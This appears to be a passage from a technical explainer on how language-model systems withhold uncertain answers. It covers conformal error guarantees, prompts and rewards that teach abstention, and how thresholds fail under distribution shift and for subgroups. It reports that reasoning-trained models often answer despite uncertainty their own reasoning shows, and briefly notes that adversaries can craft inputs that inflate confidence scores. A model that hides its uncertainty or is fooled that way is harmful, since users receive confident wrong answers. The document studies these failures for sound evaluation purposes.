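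In these tests, the average guarantee usually did not allow higher coverage than high assurance, even though it is a weaker guarantee. Wang, Ye and colleagues also ran two versions of Learn then Test, a general method that tests candidate thresholds and gives high assurance about the chosen one. Both released more answers than the new method in 51 of 60 comparisons. At present, an operator who needs a proven limit on selective risk has little reason to choose an average guarantee over high assurance.

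### Few questions that end in a wrong released answer

The second promise is easier to prove. Tightening the threshold can only reduce the number of wrong answers released, or leave it unchanged, so conformal risk control applies without any division of δ. With *N* calibration questions and *W* wrong released answers, the operator takes the most permissive threshold at which

(*W* + 1) / (*N* + 1) ≤ α

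For 1,000 questions and a 5% target, *W* can be at most 49. Adding 1 to the numerator counts the next question as if it will end in a wrong answer. This guarantees that, averaged over all calibration sets and future questions, the chance that a question ends in a wrong released answer is at most 5%.

Abbasi Yadkori, Kuzborskij and colleagues introduced conformal abstention in *Mitigating LLM Hallucinations via Conformal Abstention* (2024). Its error rate is the share of all questions, including those the system declines, that count as errors, and abstentions are not counted as errors.

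A guarantee that at most 5% of all questions get a wrong answer suits an operator who has to plan for the total number of mistakes, such as a helpline that can correct 50 wrong answers for every 1,000 calls. But someone reading an answer learns very little from this guarantee about whether that answer is right, because a system that answers only 5% of questions would meet it even if all its answers were wrong.

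### A set that probably contains a right answer

The third guarantee covers a set of answers rather than a single one. In *SAFER*, Wang, Fan and Wang (2025) draw several answers to each question and aim to return a set containing at least one right answer. They use the same calibration data twice.

The method first sets the number of samples per question. For each candidate number, it calculates a Clopper-Pearson bound on the share of questions with no right answer among the samples, then uses the smallest number whose bound is within a limit α. Next, it removes low-confidence answers from each set of samples. A second limit, β, restricts how often this step may remove every right answer from a set that had one. The combined limit on the share of sets without a right answer is α + β − αβ, which is 14.5% when α is 5% and β is 10%.

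At those settings on TriviaQA, 13.2% of the sets from Llama-3.1-8B contained no correct answer. With the same β, filtering reduced that model's average set from 7.9 answers to 5.5. Wang, Fan and Wang state the combined limit with 95% confidence, but the filtering step uses conformal risk control, whose guarantee holds only on average. The measured rate varied by about 1.6 percentage points between runs, so some runs probably exceeded 14.5%.

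SAFER improves on TRON, an earlier method that calibrated its sample size on the assumption that the model could eventually answer every question correctly. With OpenChat-3.5 and a 3% error limit for the sampling stage, more than 6% of TRON's answer sets contained no right answer. SAFER allows for questions the model cannot answer however often it tries. If even the largest permitted number of samples fails to meet the limit, SAFER produces no answer sets at all. The whole system then abstains at that limit, without identifying which individual questions the model should decline.

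A set of five or six answers can help a doctor considering possible diagnoses, because the doctor can investigate each one. A set is much less useful to a customer who asks whether a warranty covers water damage and receives both "yes" and "no". If the product picks one answer from the set to display, SAFER's guarantee does not apply to that choice.

### What no guarantee supplies

None of these methods guarantees that a system will answer a useful share of questions, and CIC and COIN both release no answers when no threshold passes. A deployer who buys a system with a certified 5% error limit should therefore ask what share of questions it answered at that limit and how often calibration failed to find a threshold.

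The guarantee also depends on the grader marking answers correctly. Dong and Shinnou count a TriviaQA answer as right if a program scores its similarity to the reference answer at 0.6 or higher, and COIN's default for such questions is 0.7. Two sentences that give different years for the same event may score high on this measure even though one is wrong. If the grader in the worked example passed half of the wrong answers and made no other mistakes, the certified limit of 8.33% would allow a true selective risk of 16.7%. Adding calibration questions with the same grader would not help, because it would only make the bound a more precise estimate of the error rate measured by that grader.

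The guarantee holds only while the system stays as it was during calibration. In the Lean-as-Judge method, which includes a program that checks formal proofs, this means freezing every part of the pipeline, from generating an answer to selecting it. If the operator changes the prompt or the way the system computes confidence, the old bound no longer applies. Recalibrating restores the guarantee, but each calibration is another chance to choose an unsafe threshold. An operator who recalibrates every month with a δ of 5% could have up to a 46% chance of choosing at least one unsafe threshold in a year, if the calibrations are independent.

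Finally, a limit on selective risk applies to the average over all released answers, so a particular answer can be more likely to be wrong than the limit suggests. Suppose that in the worked example the 100 answers with the highest scores include one error and the other 100 include nine. The same certificate covers both halves, but answers in the second half are nine times as likely to be wrong. The same averaging can hide a high error rate for one group of users. A person who receives an answer from a system with a certified limit of 10% therefore can't conclude that this answer has at least a 90% chance of being right.

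## Can a model be trained or instructed to withhold answers itself?

The selectors described so far don't change the model. They stop doubtful drafts before they reach the user. A model can also withhold answers itself, by writing "I don't know" instead of guessing. An operator can ask for this in the prompt, or a developer can train the model to do it. Both approaches reduce errors, but the same model then both answers and selects, which makes its caution harder to measure and adjust.

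### Asking for caution in the prompt

Zong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *I-CALM*, tested how well a prompt alone can get a model to withhold answers. They instructed the model to state its confidence with each answer and told it the payoffs, normally 1 point for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0.4 for "I don't know". With these payoffs, answering scores better on average than abstaining only if the chance of being right is above 70%. The prompt also included five principles, such as telling the truth and making no assumptions without evidence.

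Whenever a model abstained, the researchers asked it again and required a best guess. The guess showed whether the abstention had prevented an error or withheld a correct answer.

The questions came from PopQA, which includes many obscure facts. For comparison, the researchers ranked a model's answers by stated confidence and released the most confident ones until coverage matched I-CALM's. They also tried simply instructing the model to say "I don't know" when uncertain.

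| | Coverage of both methods | Selective risk, confidence ranking | Selective risk, I-CALM | Plain instruction: coverage | Plain instruction: selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 56.4% | 32.3% | 35.5% | 29.0% | 22.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 70.6% | 33.0% | 32.2% | 70.4% | 32.5% |
| Llama 3 8B | 44.7% | 57.1% | 51.5% | 0.2% | 12.1% |

At equal coverage, I-CALM did worse than confidence ranking for GPT-5 mini, about the same for Gemini, and clearly better for Llama, the weakest of the three models. The plain instruction is risky because it made Llama decline almost every question.

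Zong and colleagues report that I-CALM improved the quality of abstention by an average of 28.7%. They measure quality as the share of wrong answers withheld minus the share of right answers withheld. This fell by 8% for GPT-5 mini and rose by 16% for Gemini and 78% for Llama, so most of the average gain comes from Llama, a small model released in 2024.

Each part of the prompt changed how often GPT-5 mini answered. Removing the payoffs raised coverage to 76% and selective risk to 43%, while removing the principles raised them to 68% and 42%. Removing the request for confidence lowered coverage to 25% and risk to 26%. The results for all the prompts tried on this model lie close to a single curve, with fewer errors as abstention increases. This suggests that the wording mainly affects how readily GPT-5 mini abstains, and does less to improve its choice of questions to decline. For Gemini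 and Llama, adding the principles brought the largest single improvement.

GPT-5 mini did not maximize its expected payoff. In a version without the principles, raising the penalty for a wrong answer from 1 to 100 should have limited the model to answers it was more than 99% sure of, but its selective risk went from 41.8% to 42.5%. Raising the reward for abstaining from 0.4 to 40 cut the risk to 28.5%. Abstaining then earned more than a right answer, so the model should have declined every question, but it still answered 68% of the questions it could get right.

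With I-CALM, all three models scored worse under the normal payoffs than a program that always abstains. That program would score 0.4 points per question, while GPT-5 mini scored about 0.34, Gemini 0.37 and Llama 0.21. With the plain instruction, GPT-5 mini would have scored about 0.45. A prompt is therefore an easy way to make a model more cautious, but an operator has to measure the prompt's effect rather than rely on the numbers written in it.

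### A reward with three outcomes

Training can change how readily a model withholds answers. In reinforcement learning, the model answers each training question several times, a grader scores the answers, and the training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. *TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compared two ways of scoring. Both give 1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one, but the first also gives −1 for an abstention, such as "I don't know", while the second gives 0.

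The difference matters because the training method compares each answer with the others to the same question. Suppose a model answers a question twice, once with "I don't know" and once with a made-up answer. Under the two-outcome reward, both score −1 and the model learns nothing from the pair. Under the three-outcome reward, the abstention scores higher, so it becomes more likely. If the second answer had been right instead, the abstention would have scored lower and become less likely. The three-outcome reward therefore encourages abstention on questions the model keeps getting wrong and discourages it on questions the model can answer.

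The researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5-7B on CRAG, a set of factual questions with retrieved documents. The next table shows Llama's results on CRAG with the documents supplied, as shares of all questions.

| | Right | Wrong | Withheld | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 48.8% | 43.5% | 7.7% | 47% |
| Trained to copy the correct answers | 50.7% | 49.3% | 0% | 49% |
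| Two-outcome reward | 60.3% | 39.5% | 0.2% | 40% |
| Three-outcome reward | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% | 26% |

The two-outcome reward produced the most correct answers but almost eliminated abstention. The three-outcome reward lowered accuracy by less than four points and halved the number of wrong answers. On the hardest questions, which almost no method got right, the model trained this way withheld 84.5% of its answers, while some of the other models were wrong nearly every time. Three graders gave similar results.

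An older approach is to decide before training which questions the model should decline. Wei and colleagues sampled 256 answers to each training question, relabelled the question "I don't know" if all were wrong, and trained the model to copy the labels. On CRAG, this left 33.1% of answers wrong. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, the model declined 91% of the questions, although it could solve 83% of them before this training. The model trained with three outcomes declined 2.7% and got 84.6% right. A likely weakness of the labels is that they are fixed before training, while the model's knowledge changes during it.

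The gains were smaller on some unfamiliar questions. On MuSiQue, which requires combining several facts, Llama trained with three outcomes released 31% of its answers, and just over half of those were wrong. With a penalty of 1 per wrong answer, it would have scored slightly higher by withholding every answer.

### Reasoning training and unanswerable questions

Developers commonly train reasoning models, which write out their working before they answer, by rewarding only correct answers. If the result in *TruthRL* is typical, this training should weaken abstention. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) found that it did.

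Researchers tested 20 models on more than 35,000 questions that have no definite answer, mixed with others that do. Some of the unanswerable questions rest on a false premise or concern events after the model's training, and others leave out a necessary fact. For example, nobody can work out a dog's dose from "5mg/kg" without knowing the dog's weight. The researchers also made unanswerable versions of mathematics and science problems by deleting the information before the final question.

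To isolate the effect of reasoning training, AbstentionBench compared two reasoning models with the ordinary models they were built from. DeepSeek R1 Distill Llama 70B comes from Llama 3.3 70B, and s1.1 from Qwen2.5 32B. On questions that called for abstention, the reasoning versions abstained 24% less on average. This happened even in mathematics and science, where they did better on answerable questions. Letting s1.1 reason for longer raised its accuracy, but its abstention rate stayed level or fell. Results were mixed for OpenAI's o1.

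The models' reasoning often expressed uncertainty that the final answer left out. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) similarly found that reasoning models detect internally that a problem can't be solved but fail to abstain. This suggests that training rewards are partly at fault, since a model that detects a missing fact still isn't rewarded for reporting it. Kirichenko and colleagues also blame the reward, though they did not test a different one. A system prompt describing when to abstain helped both ordinary and reasoning models, without causing many needless abstentions.

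The comparison covers two pairs of models from early 2025 or before, and the program that detected abstentions agreed with human labels 88% of the time. Reasoning models can still be cautious, as GPT-5-mini, a later OpenAI reasoning model, declined most of the bare questions in the SimpleQA test by Kalai and colleagues. All SimpleQA questions have answers, so this result shows that GPT-5-mini declines more readily when it doesn't know an answer, but not that it is better at detecting a missing fact.

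### Why a fixed penalty sets one attitude to risk

Rewarding a model with 1 for a correct answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong answer teaches it to answer when its chance of being right is above 50%. That threshold may be fine for a quiz but far too low for questions about medicines. Wei and colleagues also trained Llama with other rewards for abstaining, which changed the threshold.

| Reward for abstaining | Answer if the chance exceeds | Right | Wrong | Withheld | Selective risk |
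|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 57.7% | 26.9% | 15.4% | 32% |
| 0 | 50% | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% | 26% |
| +0.5 | 75% | 50.5% | 15.8% | 33.7% | 24% |

They conclude that a reward of zero for abstaining is best, but they judge the models by a score that also gives abstentions zero. If an abstention is worth half a point, equivalent to an error penalty of 3, the model trained with +0.5 scores higher, at about 0.52 points per question against 0.49. The best model can therefore depend on the penalty, so an operator with two products and two penalties might need two models. The model trained with −0.5 scores slightly lower than the one trained with zero even if an abstention loses half a point, at 0.23 points per question against 0.25.

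The obvious remedy is to state the required accuracy in the prompt during training and adjust the penalty to match. An earlier attempt, Explicit Risk Thresholding, failed because the model behaved the same whatever accuracy the prompt specified. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets*, from October 2026, traces the failure to a step in the usual training method, which subtracts the average score of a group of answers from each score and divides by the spread of the scores.

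Suppose a group contains two right and two wrong answers. At a target of 50%, a right answer scores 1 and a wrong one −1. The average is 0 and the standard deviation is 1, so the training signal is +1 for the right answers and −1 for the wrong ones. At a target of 90%, a wrong answer scores −9, so the average is −4 and the standard deviation is 5. The right answers are now 5 above average and the wrong ones 5 below, but dividing by the standard deviation gives +1 and −1 again, so the ninefold increase in the penalty doesn't change the signal. The signal still partly depends on the target only in groups that contain right answers, wrong answers and abstentions, and such groups were rare.

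The new method, RLEC, leaves out the division. But the penalty grows without limit as the target approaches 100%, so without the division a few strict questions can dominate the training. RLEC therefore multiplies all the rewards for a target *p* by (1 − *p*)ᵇ and raises *b* gradually from 0 to 1 during training. The multiplier is the same for all three outcomes, so the break-even chance remains *p*.

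The researchers trained Qwen3 models of 4 and 30 billion parameters on 30,000 questions, half of them mathematics and half multi-step factual questions, and tested them on eight benchmarks. As the target rose from 10% to 90%, the smaller model's abstention rate rose from about 19% to 49%, and the accuracy of its released answers rose from 68% to 81%. On average, it fell nine points short of the 90% target.

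The results behind this average differed widely between subjects. On competition mathematics, accuracy generally met the target, even when the researchers changed the target one point at a time. On SimpleQA-Verified, a revised set of obscure factual questions, the larger model fell short by an average of 37 points across ten targets from 0% to 90%. The shortfall would be about the same if only 9% of its released answers were right at every target, and the model gets 8% right when it has to answer every question. Its abstentions on these questions therefore evidently did little to separate right answers from wrong ones. Reasoning can help a model notice a weak proof, but it helps less when the model has forgotten a date. The researchers make a similar point about missing knowledge.

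The model has learned to respond to the stated accuracy target, but it isn't guaranteed to meet it. When a user asks for 90% accuracy, the share of correct answers to obscure questions could be well below that.

### Training the ranking and keeping the threshold outside

Luo and colleagues avoid having to choose a penalty by training the model to rank its answers. The model outputs a confidence with each answer, and a selector outside the model applies the threshold. The reward comes from the formula for the area under the risk-coverage curve.

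At each training step, the method pools 1,536 answers, 32 to each of 48 questions, and ranks them by stated confidence. An answer gains points if it is right and loses the same number if it is wrong, and higher-ranked answers gain or lose more. In a pool of ten, the most confident answer would gain or lose 2.93 points and the least confident 0.10. The model therefore scores higher by stating more confidence in its right answers than in its wrong ones, whatever threshold an operator later chooses.

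Luo and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on multi-passage questions or on mathematics. The table shows areas under the risk-coverage curve, where lower is better.

| Reward | Trained on passages, tested on other kinds of question | Trained on maths, tested on maths | Trained on maths, tested on other kinds |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 0.44 | 0.41 | 0.49 |
| Right answers only | 0.47 | 0.28 | 0.53 |
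| Right answers and calibration | 0.46 | 0.26 | 0.47 |
| Ranking | 0.41 | 0.24 | 0.45 |

Rewarding only right answers made the model worse at selective answering on unfamiliar kinds of question. Ranking gave the best result in each column, though its margin over calibration was small after training on mathematics. Ranking needs large pools of questions. Cutting each pool from 48 questions to 32 raised the area in the first column from 0.41 to 0.47, which eliminated the advantage. The method also requires questions that a program can grade.

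*Calibrating LLMs for Selective Prediction* describes a related method, SelectLLM, which builds selection into fine-tuning and optimises the model's performance on the questions it answers. SelectLLM improved abstention over standard baselines on trivia, common-sense and medical questions.

### Twelve training runs against a selector

*Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, also from October 2026, tests instruction, training and a separate selector on one model, Qwen3-14B. The prompt states a confidence threshold τ, and the utility at that threshold is normally both the training reward and the test score. The researchers trained the model at thresholds of 60%, 75% and 90%, then tested it at 65% and 85%.

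They trained the answering model in four ways, using three random seeds for each, for a total of twelve runs. In each run, the model saw 504 trivia questions three times each and gave eight responses each time. The first version compared the responses in groups of four, and the others compared all eight. The first two versions kept one threshold per question, while the third showed every question at all three thresholds. The fourth did the same but always applied the penalty for the 75% threshold, to test whether matching the reward to the prompt makes a difference.

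To build the selector, the researchers left the answering model unchanged and had it draft four answers to each of 2,000 questions. They then trained a small add-on to the same model to judge whether a draft was right, which amounts to a trained form of P(True). They repeated this with three seeds as well. The baseline was the original model's P(True), and they calibrated both scores on another 500 questions.

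| | TriviaQA coverage | TriviaQA selective risk | TriviaQA utility | NQ-Open utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction only | 79.4% | 42.9% | −0.141 | −0.279 |
| Trained, groups of four, one threshold | 27.5% | 28.7% | −0.009 | −0.038 |
| Trained, groups of eight, one threshold | 31.0% | 25.7% | −0.001 | −0.036 |
| Trained, groups of eight, all thresholds | 27.6% | 22.1% | +0.009 | −0.023 |
| Trained, all thresholds, fixed penalty | 46.3% | 31.0% | −0.027 | −0.077 |
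| Calibrated P(True) | 20.2% | 23.0% | +0.024 | −0.031 |
| Trained selector | 30.9% | 14.5% | +0.042 | −0.012 |
| Always abstain | 0% | none | 0 | 0 |

On TriviaQA, the selector released 50% more answers than calibrated P(True), with a much lower error rate. Its utility was 0.018 higher (99% interval 0.010 to 0.026), and the gain appeared with all three seeds. Refitting the original P(True) score to the selector's 8,000 graded drafts brought no improvement, so the selector must have learned to detect something that score did not measure.

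Nearly all of the selector's extra coverage on average comes from the 85% threshold. There, the selector released 20.9% of answers, and 11.3% of those were wrong, while P(True) released only two answers out of 2,000, both right. At the 65% threshold, coverage was about 40% for both methods, and the selector cut the risk from 23.0% to 16.2%.

None of the three changes to reinforcement learning gave a consistent gain. Larger groups added 0.008 to utility on average, showing all the thresholds added 0.010, and matching the penalty to the prompt added 0.036, but all three intervals include zero. With one seed, matching the penalty made the result worse. All four versions still did far better than the untrained model with the same kind of prompt, whose utility was −0.141, so the training taught the model to abstain.

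The training hardly taught the model to follow the threshold. Raising the threshold from 65% to 85% lowered coverage by only about two points, whether or not the penalty had varied during training. The scoring scale may explain why. A right answer scores 1 − τ and a wrong one −τ, so the gap is always 1. When all eight responses are attempts at an answer, subtracting their average removes τ entirely. RLEC ends its training on the same scale but starts on one where the gap is 2 at a target of 50% and 10 at a target of 90%. When its developers used the final scale throughout, their model also failed to distinguish between the targets. The Qwen3-14B runs were also much smaller, with 504 questions against RLEC's 30,000, so a better training method might well bring the model's performance closer to the selector's.

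On NQ-Open, a set of real search questions, even the selector scored below a system that always abstains. The selector released 9.5% of its answers, and 43% of those were wrong. This was better than the 63.6% for P(True), but still too many errors for thresholds of 65% and 85%. The researchers had calibrated both scores on trivia and applied them to NQ-Open unchanged.

Grading all these answers by exact matching made the results look worse than they were. One person reviewed 150 responses, starting from labels proposed by ChatGPT, and found that 40 marked wrong were correct. Responses outside the review kept their original grades. The corrections left the selector's advantage on TriviaQA almost unchanged, at 0.018. On NQ-Open, they raised its utility to −0.004, which is too close to zero to tell whether the selector beats always abstaining.

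The study is also limited to one model, short English questions and three seeds. The selector learned from four times as many questions as the trained models, but its three runs took 1.9 hours in total on a single machine, compared with 23.7 hours for the twelve reinforcement-learning runs. The researchers planned no direct statistical test between the selector and the trained models. For a team with little computing power, the selector looks like the better method to try first, but the experiment can't show what a large laboratory could achieve by training the model itself.

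### Choosing where to put the decision

A model that withholds its own answers is simple to run because it needs no second call and no access to token probabilities. It therefore also works in products that reach the model through a text interface. Training can also change how the model responds to questions it would otherwise guess at, whereas a selector can only discard the guess. However, the developer has to do the training, and few operators of closed models can do it themselves.

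When a selector withholds an answer, the operator still has the draft and its score, and can grade a sample of withheld drafts to estimate how many correct answers customers didn't receive. If the model itself replies "I don't know", the operator has no draft to grade. I-CALM recovers this information by asking a second question after each abstention that requires a best guess, but this takes another call.

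Changing the error limit is also easier with a selector. The operator adjusts a threshold, and raising it can only withhold more answers. A model that takes its target from the prompt may respond unevenly to changes in that target, as Moon's small models did. RLEC shows that training can make the response much smoother, at least on average. Across the ten targets, its larger model also achieved higher utility (0.261) than a model trained to state calibrated confidence and whose answers were filtered externally (0.236). Among the smaller models, however, RLEC's scored lower (0.214 against 0.235), and the two larger models had about equally good risk-coverage curves.

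An operator can in principle certify an error limit with either a target in the prompt or a threshold on draft scores. The operator would treat each target as a candidate rule and calculate an upper bound on its errors, as for a threshold. But the model would have to answer the whole calibration set again for each target, whereas the same scored drafts can be used to test every threshold.

The two approaches can be combined. Luo and colleagues train the model to give more useful confidence estimates and leave the threshold to the operator. Zong and colleagues show how to apply a certified threshold to the confidence that their prompt elicits. This division seems the most practical at present, because training improves the confidence estimates, which the operator can't do alone, and the organisation responsible for errors still decides how many to accept.

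## Does the safeguard hold when users, questions or models change?

An operator chooses a threshold by testing it on past questions. Distribution shift is a difference between those questions and the ones the system receives in production. After a shift, the same threshold can let through far more errors.

Suppose a retailer's assistant mostly answers questions about deliveries and returns, and a few about a new trade-in scheme. Of the answers it releases, 4% are wrong for deliveries and returns, and 20% are wrong for trade-ins. When trade-in questions make up 5% of released answers, selective risk is 0.95 × 4% + 0.05 × 20%, or 4.8%. The retailer then advertises the scheme, and the trade-in share grows to 40%. Selective risk rises to 0.6 × 4% + 0.4 × 20%, or 10.4%, even though the threshold and the error rate for each kind of question are unchanged. A certificate from a procedure such as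 CIC does not cover this change, because it relies on future questions resembling the calibration questions.

Thresholds transfer more easily when the new questions are of the same kind. *Knowing When to Quit* (2026) set thresholds to withhold a chosen share of answers on one random half of a test set, then applied them to the other half. On average, the share withheld was within 1.2 percentage points of the target. Error rates are harder to reproduce than abstention rates. Phillips and colleagues tuned thresholds on entropy scores to keep Ministral 8B's error rate on biomedical questions within strict limits, but the error rate on new questions of the same kind was well above those limits.

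### One score, two meanings

Kamath and colleagues introduced this problem to question answering in 2020. They trained BERT, an early language model, to find answers in Wikipedia passages, then tested it on an equal mix of questions of the same kind and questions from one of five other collections, such as trivia and news. The model got 81% of the familiar questions right, but only 18% to 48% of the others. Its confidence fell on unfamiliar questions, but not by enough to reflect its lower accuracy. Answers with a score of 0.6 were right about 80% of the time on familiar questions and 45% of the time on unfamiliar ones, so a threshold of 0.6 that suits familiar questions is much too low for unfamiliar ones.

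Withholding answers to all unfamiliar questions would also discard the many that are correct. Kamath and colleagues instead trained a scorer on the lengths of the passage and the answer and the model's five highest probabilities. Half of its training questions were familiar, and half came from a collection that was not in the test. At 80% accuracy, this scorer let the model answer 56% of questions, only slightly more than the 54% with a scorer trained on familiar questions alone and well below the 75% with a perfect ranking. Examples of unfamiliar questions helped most when they resembled the ones in the test, but an operator can't collect such examples for questions nobody has foreseen.

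Newer models have the same difficulty. In *SHIFT-JEV*, Saeed, Kumar and colleagues (2026) studied Qwen3 models that pick one option from a list, as a system does when it sends a customer's message to the right team. The researchers certified thresholds for a 10% error limit, with 90% assurance, and then applied them under nine changed conditions, including new subjects, different proportions of each answer and reworded options. Three training runs for each model gave 27 tests.

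| | Tests above the limit, 0.6B model | Average error, 0.6B | Coverage, 0.6B | Tests above the limit, 4B model | Average error, 4B | Coverage, 4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the chosen option | 15 of 27 | 16.0% | 43% | 5 of 27 | 7.7% | 56% |
| Trained score | 5 of 27 | 6.4% | 38% | 3 of 27 | 4.8% | 56% |
| Trained score, stricter threshold | 3 of 27 | 5.2% | 35% | 2 of 27 | 3.6% | 52% |

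The trained score also uses the number of options and the gap between the top two. This probably explains its advantage, since a probability of 0.6 means something different in a list of four options than in a list of 77. For the last row, Saeed and colleagues certified one threshold on familiar tasks and another on two unfamiliar ones, then applied the stricter of the two. They found this rule only after looking at the results, so it needs a fresh test. The 27 tests also share questions, which makes the counts less precise than they look.

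In a tenth condition, the researchers removed the correct option, so every choice was wrong. With the trained score and the threshold from the second row, the smaller model still released 64% of its answers and the larger one 83%. Evidently, a selector can miss a change that makes every answer wrong if the question looks ordinary.

If the model knows too little about the new material, no threshold helps much. *Reliable Financial Named Entity Recognition Under Domain Shift* (2026) tested small models that pick out names in financial text. On familiar text, releasing only the 40% of sentences with the best scores cut the share containing an error from 34% to below 2%. On somewhat different text, the share fell from 59% to between 15% and 25%, but only when few sentences were released. On the least similar text, about 95% of sentences contained an error, and selecting by any of the scores failed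 to produce a usefully large set of sentences without errors.

A shift can also make a threshold too strict. In one test by Salem and colleagues, a threshold set on hard science questions withheld nearly every answer to easy ones, although releasing them all would have given an error rate of only 0.8%. When the threshold was set on easy questions and applied to hard ones, Qwen3-4B had an error rate of 23.3%, against a limit of 10%. Even a trained selector may need recalibrating for a new set of questions. In *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, a Qwen3-14B selector calibrated on trivia scored lower on NQ-Open than always abstaining would have. People can also craft inputs that raise a confidence score, so a threshold tuned on ordinary questions does not protect against an adversary.

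### How an average hides a badly served group

Even before the advertising began, the retailer's customers who asked about trade-ins got wrong answers 20% of the time, while the retailer could truthfully report an overall error rate of 4.8%. The same could happen to people who write in a second language or claim an uncommon benefit. A small group has little effect on the average, so the operator may not notice its high error rate.

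Raising the threshold may not help such a group. *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (Jones, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) examined five collections of images and text from which models were known to learn shortcuts that fail for some groups. In one task, the system had to decide whether one sentence follows from another. When it withheld half its answers, accuracy rose from 65% to 75% for the worst group and from 77% to 95% for the second-worst, so the gap between them grew from 12 points to 20.

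In a test on hair colour in photographs, accuracy for the worst-performing group fell as the system withheld more answers. A model that relies on a shortcut can make confident errors. For example, doctors often treat fluid around the lung with a chest tube, so a model trained on chest X-rays can learn to look for the tube instead of the fluid. It then fails on patients who have fluid but no tube, who are the most likely to need a diagnosis. If the model is more confident in its wrong answers about a group than in its right ones, a stricter confidence threshold removes the right answers first.

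Jones and colleagues also trained models to be about equally accurate for every group, and withholding answers then helped all the groups. This remedy requires training data labeled by group, and an operator who rents a finished model can't apply it.

Similar gaps appear in language models. Salem and colleagues divided science questions into easy, medium and hard, and certified a single threshold for a 10% error limit. The three models they tested had overall error rates that averaged between 5% and 7%. But in every setting, with and without a shift, at least one difficulty group exceeded 10% in 70% to 96% of trials.

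They then reproduced the retailer's problem by calibrating on equal numbers of easy, medium and hard questions and testing on a set that was half hard. The overall error rate exceeded 10% in 47% of trials for Qwen3-4B and 32% for Llama-3.1-8B, compared with 11% and 9% when the mix stayed the same. Many of these breaches must have been small, because Qwen's average error rate after the shift was 9.9%. The researchers had sorted the questions by difficulty using the answering model's own uncertainty, which could itself have caused the failure. When they used a different model's uncertainty instead, the error rate still exceeded 10% in 31% and 36% of trials, so the sorting method does not fully explain the failure.

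### What a guarantee for each group costs

Giving each difficulty group its own threshold reduced those 47% and 32% failure rates to zero. Salem and colleagues built a more elaborate method, HG-CRC, which arranges groups in a tree, with all questions at the root and narrower groups on the branches. It works in three steps:

1. Divide δ, the permitted chance of failure, among all the groups in the tree.
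2. Starting with the narrowest groups, find the most permissive threshold whose Clopper-Pearson bound meets the error limit. Calibrate each broader group only on questions that its narrower groups would not answer.
3. In service, try the threshold for the narrowest group first. If the answer fails it, or the group has no certified threshold, try the next broader group, and abstain if none accepts the answer.

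The next table compares HG-CRC with a single threshold when the mix of questions stays the same.

| | Coverage, single threshold | Coverage, HG-CRC | Selective risk, single threshold | Selective risk, HG-CRC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 84.9% | 47.8% | 7.0% | 1.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 69.5% | 47.5% | 6.7% | 2.0% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 29.4% | 8.4% | 5.4% | 2.5% |

HG-CRC stayed within the 10% error limit in all 500 trials for Qwen and Llama, but it lowered coverage by 37 percentage points for Qwen and 22 for Llama. The error rate was near 2%, which suggests that HG-CRC withheld many answers it could safely have released. Dividing δ accounts for about 11 of Qwen's 37 lost points, and most of the rest comes from calibrating the broader groups on the harder questions left over.

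Salem and colleagues also tested whether the tree itself caused the improvement. They tightened the single threshold until its coverage matched HG-CRC's. For Qwen, the worst group then exceeded the limit in 1.0% of trials with either method. For Llama, it did so in 2.0% of trials with the single threshold and 2.2% with HG-CRC. The groups were safer mainly because the system answered fewer questions. HG-CRC does find a safe level of coverage automatically, whereas the researchers needed its result to set the matching single threshold.

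HG-CRC's formal guarantee is weaker than it appears. The method divides δ among the groups but not among the 100 candidate thresholds it tries for each group, and the proof does not account for picking the most permissive threshold that passes. Small groups may also have too few answers to certify. With five groups and a δ of 5%, each group gets 1%, so certifying a 10% limit takes at least 44 released calibration answers, all correct. The operator must also be able to tell which group a question belongs to.

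Even if every group stays below the same error limit, the system will abstain more often for a group whose questions are hard for the model. Operators should therefore report coverage as well as errors for each group. Otherwise, a system could appear fair because it rarely answers one group's questions.

### When the model, prompt or documents change

Changing the system can also invalidate a threshold, even if users keep asking the same questions. Salem and colleagues measured this by changing only Qwen3-4B's prompt.

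| Prompt | Coverage, old threshold | Selective risk, old threshold | Coverage, new threshold | Selective risk, new threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 86.9% | 7.3% | 86.9% | 7.3% |
| More formal wording | 90.0% | 7.8% | 90.0% | 7.8% |
| Request for step-by-step reasoning | 67.4% | 20.3% | 36.0% | 6.7% |

The formal wording made almost no difference, but the request for reasoning nearly tripled the error rate. Coverage fell at the same time, so an operator who watched only coverage would have thought the system had become more cautious. Recalibrating brought the error rate back below 10% but cut the remaining coverage by almost half. An operator can't tell from the wording alone how a new prompt will affect the error rate, so every change needs a test.

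A new model version may change both the answers and the scores. Compression, which stores a model's numbers less precisely to make it cheaper to run, may do the same. When Salem and colleagues compressed their models from 16 bits per number to 4 and recalibrated, error rates stayed below 10%, but coverage fell from 85% to 76% for Qwen and from 29% to 6% for Gemma. They did not test the old thresholds on the compressed models, so the experiment doesn't show whether error rates would have stayed below 10% without recalibration.

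Saeed and colleagues recalibrated after retraining their models on new kinds of request, using 160 graded examples for each kind. For one kind, the larger model then answered 67% of requests, and 3.5% of those answers were wrong. For another, the smaller model released only five answers out of 400, and two were wrong. On its original tasks, the smaller model's error rate was 11.6%, above the 10% limit. These figures come from one training run, but they suggest that 160 examples are too few to rely on.

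Many products also draw on a store of documents, and changes there can be harder to spot. If a retailer adds the manuals for 500 new appliances, a search may start to return the page for a similar appliance. The assistant would then give an answer that matches its source and scores well but describes the wrong appliance. The facts may also change while the documents stay the same. In Full Fact's test, several chatbots gave an outdated figure for the asylum payment. That figure would have counted as correct in a calibration set graded before the rate rose, and a model could still give it with the same high score.

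An operator can limit these risks by keeping a fixed version of the model where the supplier offers one. Before switching, the operator can run the new version on a calibration set with up-to-date answers and choose a new threshold. Changes the supplier makes without notice will show up only in monitoring.

### Monitoring by grading a sample

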